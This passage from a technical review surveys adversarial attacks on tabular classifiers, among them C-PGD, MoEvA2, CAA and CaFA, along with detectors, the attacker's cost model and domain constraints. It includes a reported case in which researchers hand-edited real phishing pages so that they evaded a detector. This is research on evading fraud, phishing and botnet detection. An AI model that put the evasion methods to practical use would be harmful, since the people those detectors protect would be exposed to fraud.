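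On the Twitter data, the substitute attacks changed about 7 of the 115 features. An autoencoder, which flags records that it reconstructs poorly, still flagged every altered record for most of these attacks. An isolation forest, which flags records that random splits isolate quickly, flagged no altered records from any of the attacks. Both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of ordinary records.

The autoencoder flagged 85% to 100% of the altered records in nearly every test on the video data, but far fewer on the intensive-care data for most of the substitute attacks. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that query the model, succeeded on about 98% of the intensive-care records and produced few anomalies, so a high success rate doesn't always require unusual records.

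The second test, which the researchers call a consistency test, uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It flags a record if any feature's contribution is outside the range for ordinary records. Comparing each record only with ordinary records in its predicted class usually caught more attacks. For HopSkipJump on the video data's random forest, detection rose from 0% to 87.6%. In a few cases detection fell, which shouldn't happen if the test uses simple minimum and maximum values, because the range for one class can't be wider than the range for all classes together. The published description of the test therefore seems incomplete.

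### Does the attacker need to look typical?

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that an attacker on tabular data may care more about the cost of an attack than about whether anyone could notice it. A fraudster wants a payment to go through at a profit, and a strange record serves this purpose as well as a typical one if the system accepts it. Attackers may also gain more from some records than from others, which a success rate ignores. Kireev and colleagues therefore limit the attacker by a budget, $c(x,x') \le B$, or by a minimum profit:

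$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

Here $c$ is the cost of turning record $x$ into $x'$, $g$ is the gain if the attack succeeds, and $\tau$ is the least profit the attacker will accept. Their attack greedily searches a graph whose nodes are possible records for one that meets the chosen limit. Neither limit depends on how many similar records exist.

The reply to this objection is that a defender can filter out unusual records before the classifier's decision takes effect. The filter then affects the attacker's profit. If it rejects the altered record with probability $q$, the expected profit is

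$$(1-q)\,g(x') - c(x,x')$$

Suppose a fraudulent payment is worth 500 euros. The fraudster can disguise it with an odd combination of details for 10 euros, or make it look typical by buying an established account for 300 euros.

| Disguise | Cost | Profit with no filter | Chance of rejection by the filter | Expected profit with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd combination | €10 | €490 | 90% | €40 |
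| Established account | €300 | €200 | 5% | €175 |

Kireev and colleagues' objection holds when there is no filter, because the odd payment is then the better choice. The filter makes the typical payment better, although the odd one remains profitable. A fraudster who could attempt the odd payment 30 times for the same 300 euros would expect a profit of 1,200 euros. So even with the filter, the typical payment is better only if the fraudster has few attempts, for example because the bank blocks the card after a rejection.

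The reply also holds only if the defender can tolerate false alarms. In Itzhakev and colleagues' tests on intensive-care data, the autoencoder flagged 3.8% of ordinary records. If one record in 1,000 were altered, a filter with that false-alarm rate would raise about 38 false alarms for each real attack, even if it caught every altered record. A bank could hold 3.8% of ordinary large loan applications for review, but a network that automatically dropped 3.8% of its ordinary connections would be hard to use.

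An attacker who knows about the filter can try to fool it along with the classifier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported bypassing ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The seven attacks Itzhakev and colleagues tested did not target their detectors, so the detection rates could be lower against an attacker who did.

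## 2021 to 2026: enforcing relations during the attack, and projection tried again

An altered record that looks typical may still break a domain constraint. To avoid this, FENCE and AJSMA adjusted related features after each change, while the 2021 projection enforced the relations only after the attack had finished. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) instead made the constraints part of the attack's objective. Their two attacks, C-PGD and MoEvA2, can run on any table once someone has written down its constraints.

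### Rules as penalties

Both attacks translate each rule into a penalty that measures how far a record is from satisfying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of several values | Distance from $a$ to the nearest of them |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties |

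One of their datasets contains loan applications. A loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Suppose an attack produces a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total. The penalty is

$$\min(\lvert 40-36 \rvert, \lvert 40-60 \rvert) + \max(0,\ 12-10) = 4 + 2 = 6$$

PGD changes the input to increase the model's error, while C-PGD changes it to increase the error minus the penalties. Suppose the error rises by 0.4 for each extra open account and falls by 0.1 for each extra account in total. PGD would raise the number of open accounts and lower the total, which makes the violation worse. The penalty shifts the two slopes to -0.6 and 0.9, so C-PGD lowers the number of open accounts and raises the total.

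A penalty doesn't guarantee a valid record. It drops to zero as soon as the record satisfies the rule, and the attack then starts raising the number of open accounts again. If each additional open account raised the error by 3, that increase would still exceed the added penalty, and the record would stay invalid.

C-PGD uses penalties only for convex rules. The choice between 36 and 60 months is not convex, because the values between them are invalid. C-PGD repairs features under such rules directly in each round. The loan data also contain a complicated equation for the monthly instalment $I$:

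$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

where $L$ is the amount, $R$ the monthly interest rate and $T$ the term in months. A loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month costs \$332 a month over 36 months and \$222 over 60, so an attack that changes the term must also change the instalment.

### Searching without derivatives

MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm. It needs the model's output probabilities but no derivatives, so it also works on random forests. It proceeds as follows:

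1. It fills a population with copies of the original record, which is valid.
2. It combines the feature values of pairs of records and makes random changes to the mutable features.
3. It scores each new record on three quantities: the probability of the malicious class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty.
4. It favours records that no other record beats on all three, and repeats the process.

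The attack succeeds if it finds a record that fools the model, stays within the distance limit and has a penalty of zero. Simonetto and colleagues compared it with PGD, C-PGD, and PGD followed by a solver that looked for a valid record nearby. They tested neural networks on the loan data and on the botnet traffic that Chernikova and Oprea had used for FENCE. These are the percentages of original records for which each attack found a valid record, a misclassified record, and one that was both:

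| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: misclassified | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: misclassified | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the loan dataset, the solver rarely found a valid record within the distance limit. On the botnet dataset, it always found one, but the detector classified every one correctly. MoEvA2 found valid records that fooled the same models almost every time, so testing with the solver alone would have made both models look perfectly safe under their constraints.

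The loan network was already weak, with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so the loan result is less alarming than it looks.

MoEvA2 did much worse on random forests. On the botnet traffic, it succeeded for only 5.4% of records, although the rules were the same as for the neural network. On a malware dataset, it found valid records and misclassified records for every original, but records that were both valid and misclassified for only 39.3%. The rules may have partly protected that model, or a longer search might have found more such records.

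Simonetto and colleagues also proposed adding non-convex constraints as a defence, and reported that this worked as well as retraining on adversarial examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggested a related defence that gives the model extra features calculated from the others with complicated formulas. Such a defence may depend on keeping the formulas secret, since an attacker who knows them can recalculate the extra features after every change.

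### CAPGD and CAA

Three of the same researchers returned to C-PGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They suspected that it failed partly because its steps shrank on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress. Their replacement, CAPGD, starts with a step of twice the distance limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped rising. Each move also carries over part of the previous one.

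CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the area around the original contains only misleading invalid records. It also adjusts features in every round so that the equations between them hold, because penalties alone rarely make them hold exactly.

The researchers then combined CAPGD with MoEvA2 into an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MoEvA2 only on records where CAPGD fails. They tested it on five neural network architectures for tabular data and four use cases: phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic and survival in intensive care. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans, with an l2 limit of 0.5. They counted invalid records as correctly classified.

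Here are two of the architectures, TabNet and STG. The figures are the model's accuracy on the attacked class, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Use case | Model | Before attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
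| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% |

CAA had the best score in 17 of the 20 settings, including three ties with MoEvA2. In two others, no attack had any effect, and in the last, an earlier graph-search attack did slightly better. CAA's high ranking is to be expected, since it tries CAPGD and then MoEvA2 and should do at least as well as either. Its practical advantage is speed on some datasets. It was up to five times as fast as MoEvA2 on the loan data, but slightly slower on botnet traffic, where the time spent on CAPGD was wasted.

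In each use case, TabNet and STG faced the same rules and distance limit, but TabNet's accuracy collapsed while STG kept most of its accuracy, so the constraints alone can't explain why STG was more robust. With the rules unchanged, adversarial training raised another architecture's accuracy under CAA on the loan data from 0% to 63%. It also slightly raised that architecture's accuracy on unaltered records.

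The botnet data have 360 relations between features, and CAPGD fooled no additional models there. The researchers say that CAPGD becomes less effective as constraints become more numerous or involve more features. A test using only derivatives would have made all five botnet detectors look invulnerable.

Even the search results depended heavily on the amount of computation. One botnet detector kept an accuracy of 94.0% after the standard 100 rounds of search, but fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. STG and one other architecture still resisted after 1,000 rounds.

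### CaFA: rules that allow exceptions

Ben-Tov and colleagues went back to repairing records after the attack. Their system, CaFA, has the same three stages as the 2021 method, but they changed each one. It learns rules from data, attacks the model, and then uses a solver to make the result valid.

CaFA's rules are denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. The loan equation implies one, where the letters with a prime belong to a second loan:

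$$\neg\big(T = T' \wedge R \ge R' \wedge L \ge L' \wedge I < I'\big)$$

If two loans have the same term, the one whose rate and amount are at least as high cannot have a lower instalment. CaFA checks an altered record against a record from the training data. If the training record is the \$10,000 loan with an instalment of \$332, an altered loan of \$12,000 at the same rate and term breaks the rule with an instalment of \$300. An instalment of \$340 passes, although the correct figure is \$399. Denial constraints can therefore use exact numbers without grouping them into bins, but each comparison gives only a bound.

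The mining program, FastADC, keeps a constraint even if up to 1% of the data violate it. It found far more constraints than CaFA could use. The researchers ranked them, preferring short rules with strong support in the data, and tested sets of different sizes on the bank marketing data, where they had also measured the completeness and soundness of Valiant's rules:

| Rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
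|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's, $k=1$ | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000 as the best balance. It still rejects about one real customer in eight, so some of the altered records it rejects may also be possible.

### Steps that fit each feature

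CaFA's attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to columns with different types and scales. A step of 1 adds one character to a web address but takes a proportion from 0 all the way to 1. TabPGD therefore multiplies the step for feature $i$ by the feature's range $R_i$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha R_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the model's error. It rounds whole numbers and keeps each numerical feature within one-thirtieth of its range from the original value. For a categorical feature, it adds up the derivatives from all the rounds so far and selects the category with the largest total, so the one-hot encoding always stays valid. It stops at the first misclassification or after 100 rounds.

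In the published procedure, each step is one three-thousandth of a feature's range. A count that ranges over 300 would therefore move by 0.1 per round, and rounding to the nearest whole number would cancel the move. The program probably handles this in a way the paper doesn't describe.

TabPGD can still change many features at once. An optional addition called CWL0, based on Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack, runs TabPGD repeatedly and freezes one feature after each run. It freezes the feature with the lowest score

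$$p_i = \frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$. The product $g_i\delta_i$ estimates how much this change contributed to the model's error. JSMA builds up a change one feature at a time, whereas CWL0 starts with a change to many features and removes the least useful ones.

The solver then repairs any record that breaks a relation. It lets as few features change as possible, up to half of them. The repaired record must also respect the column types and limits on the size of the change. However, the solver doesn't use the classifier, and the researchers leave adding it to future work.

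### What the new repair achieved

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets: phishing pages (10 features), the bank's customers (11) and Adult, which predicts income from census data (13). Their main networks had five hidden layers of 128 neurons and accuracies of 94.7%, 89.0% and 86.1%. The table gives the feasible success rate under the 5,000 denial constraints, averaged over three runs with 1,000 test records each:

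| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD, then repair | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then repair | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| PGD, then repair | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |

By the published formula, these rates cover all test records, including any that the model misclassified before the attack. The bank model was wrong about 11% of the time, so MoEvA2's 8.8% rate may not reflect any effect of the attack. PGD and C-PGD also used a step of 1 and a limit of 100 for every feature, which suits some columns far better than others. CaFA's advantage over them therefore comes from both better scaling and its other changes.

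On the phishing data, repair raised the share of valid TabPGD records from 19.4% to 88.5%. It also returned some records to their correct class, lowering the misclassified share from 99.8% to 78.5%. The feasible success rate still rose from 19.3% to 67.0%.

CWL0 helped most when there was no repair, raising the feasible success rate on phishing from 19.3% to 47.4%. After repair, plain TabPGD did better. CWL0 keeps only the minimum changes an attack needs, which probably leaves the record just across the class boundary, where any further change by the solver can move it back.

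CWL0 reduced the average number of features changed in valid and successful phishing records from 5.5 to 3.1 of the 10. MoEvA2 changed only 2.0 features, but its largest change to a numerical feature averaged 20% of the range, compared with 2% for CaFA with CWL0.

Both versions of CaFA took roughly as long as PGD per record and ran faster than the other attacks that used constraints. The solver took much of that time, but less when the attack had changed fewer features. On TabNet models, CaFA with CWL0 also beat MoEvA2 on all three datasets, with feasible success rates of 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7%.

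### From a row to a working page

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether real pages could be made to match the records their attacks produced. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, extracted the pages' features, and ran several attacks on those features. They then edited the pages' addresses and HTML by hand to match each altered record.

In one example, CaFA specified an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and a function that sends form data by email. The researchers put this function in a part of the page's script that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the detector no longer detected it.

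The best versions of the attack produced working pages that evaded the detector in six of the 11 cases, or about 55%. A sample this small leaves the true rate very uncertain. The domain was also unusually convenient for an attacker, because a phisher controls the whole page, whereas an intruder controls only one side of a network connection.

The denial constraints did not improve this result, as a version of CaFA that only kept the number of changed features low did just as well without them. One reason is that the mined rules did not cover some relations between proportions of links, such as the fact that the shares of empty and external links cannot add up to more than 1. To save computing time, the researchers had restricted each comparison to the same feature in two records, so no rule could express a sum. Some repaired records therefore satisfied all 5,000 rules but described an impossible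 page.

### The 2021 claim, tested again

The 2021 study had concluded that constraints make models more robust. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their attacks under Valiant's rules at $k=1$, as the earlier study had. On the phishing data, TabPGD with CWL0 achieved a feasible success rate of 87.6%, while the highest rate in the 2021 study was 60.0%. The table shows each attack without and with repair. Invalid records count as failures in both cases.

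| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3% / 67.1% | 54.3% / 26.9% | 24.5% / 51.2% |
| TabPGD | 54.7% / 82.5% | 66.9% / 88.5% | 79.0% / 82.7% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 77.7% / 87.6% | 68.2% / 87.8% | 79.9% / 83.2% |

The gains from repair mean that an attacker who knows the rules does better than one who ignores them and has the invalid records thrown out, not that constraints make attacks easier.

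A repair that leaves valid records unchanged can't reduce the number of valid successes. PGD's number fell on the bank data, so the solver must have changed some records that already satisfied Valiant's rules, perhaps to correct column types or to bring large changes within the limit.

Measuring protection requires comparing an attacker bound by the rules with one free to break them. In the paper's main tests without any rules, PGD fooled the networks on every record in each dataset, and TabPGD fooled them on 99.8% of phishing records, 77.1% of bank records and 86.6% of Adult records. On the bank data, Valiant's rules appear to lower PGD's success rate by 73 percentage points and leave TabPGD's unchanged. On phishing, they appear to lower PGD's rate by 33 points and TabPGD's by 17.

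These differences are approximate, because the two sets of tests may have used different settings. TabPGD even did better on the bank data with the rules than without them. But the estimated protection changes so much with the choice of attack that it mostly reflects which attack was used.

The 2021 and 2025 studies share one dataset, Phishing, and their methods compare as follows:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
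|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Bins for continuous features | Found by OPTICS | Six, found by k-means |
| Network | One layer of 20 neurons | Five layers of 128 neurons |
| Change to a numerical feature | 0.01 per round, up to 35 rounds | At most one-thirtieth of its range |
| Features the solver may free | 20% | As few as possible, up to 50% |
| Record still invalid after repair | Counts as correctly classified | Counts as a failed attack |

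The bottom row is the same rule in different words, so the studies count the same way but disagree about what the count means. As Ben-Tov and colleagues read the 2021 results, 60% of PGD's records were valid after repair and all of those fooled the model, while the other 40% were invalid. On that reading, all the apparent protection against PGD came from a solver that could free only two features.

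The 2021 saliency attack, CSP, also reached 60%, but for a different reason. About 80% of its records were valid before repair, and all were valid afterwards. The repair left the valid 80% unchanged, so it can explain at most 20 of the 40 points by which CSP fell short of 100%. In at least half of its failures, CSP produced a record that was valid without repair but didn't fool the model. A better attack might have succeeded on those records under the same rules.

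Ben-Tov and colleagues credit CaFA's higher success mainly to its handling of different kinds of features and to freeing as few features as possible during repair. The second explanation fits the evidence well. The first explains CaFA's advantage over ordinary PGD better than its advantage over the 2021 attacks, whose steps were already in proportion to each feature's range if the features were scaled to between 0 and 1, as is usual. CaFA's tight limit on how far features can move may matter more. A numerical feature could move by 0.35 of its range over 35 rounds of the 2021 attack but by only 0.03 in TabPGD, so TabPGD was less likely to move it into a forbidden bin.

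The rules may also have become looser. The 2021 method had about 8,400 candidate clauses for ten features, which implies roughly 2.5 values per feature. With six bins for each continuous feature, the rules at $k=1$ accept more. However, when Ben-Tov's team tried to reproduce the 2021 version of PGD under their own rules, it succeeded only 32.4% of the time, well below the 60% reported in 2021. This suggests that looser rules don't explain the gap. The original program wasn't public, so their reproduction may also have differed from it.

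The comparison therefore undermines the 2021 inference, at least for the phishing data and rules of this kind. It doesn't cover NSL-KDD, the other 2021 dataset, because none of the 2025 tests used network traffic. Constraints may also still protect a model in some cases. On the bank data, replacing Valiant's rules with the 5,000 denial constraints cut TabPGD's feasible success rate from 88.5% to 28.4%. In a separate test on the same data, CaFA's rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as the researchers moved from a poor set of denial constraints to a good one.

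Even that drop is partly due to incomplete repair, since 43% of TabPGD's bank records still broke a denial constraint after the solver had finished. MoEvA2's results on the botnet data show how misleading such failures can be, but on the bank data MoEvA2 did even worse than TabPGD. The bank model may be safer under strict rules, or both attacks may be missing valid records that it would misclassify.

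These experiments also used networks trained on a single table. Nassiri et al. (2026) attacked tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables before seeing a new one, but applied no protocol rules. Their results therefore can't show how well such models resist attacks restricted to valid records.

### The saliency map as a replaceable part

CSP may have failed on valid records because its saliency map chose poor features. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) tested the map separately from the rest of the attack. They took apart eight known attacks, including JSMA and PGD, and recombined the parts into 576 attacks. Each used a version of JSMA's saliency map, one derived from DeepFool, or none. The JSMA version ignored the target class and allowed changes in both directions, like the untargeted form of CSP.

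An l0 attack without a saliency map still changes one feature per round, but it selects the feature with the largest derivative and does not apply JSMA's sign conditions. With a suitable loss, it could change features that JSMA on logits rejects, such as feature 3 in the four-feature example.

On MNIST, JSMA ranked 30th of 192 l0 attacks in the paper's table and 32nd in its text. It had to change 17% of the pixels to bring the model's accuracy below 1%, while the best attack had to change 10%. The researchers attribute this to the saliency map, and report that replacing it with DeepFool's or removing it was almost always better.

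They also compared components across seven datasets and all three distance measures. Leaving out the saliency map worked better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons involving that option. Yet they conclude that JSMA's map is likely to beat DeepFool's for l0 attacks on MNIST. A difference in measures may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding, which counts the changes needed to bring accuracy below 1%, while the later conclusion considers accuracy at every budget. An attack using JSMA's map could succeed on most images with few changes and still need many for the last few.

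The ranking of l0 attacks was similar on most of the datasets, which included Phishing, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. JSMA's saliency map may therefore be a poor choice for tabular data too. But Sheatsley and colleagues enforced no domain constraints in these tests, so none of the 576 attacks had to account for how changing one feature would force changes in others under those constraints.
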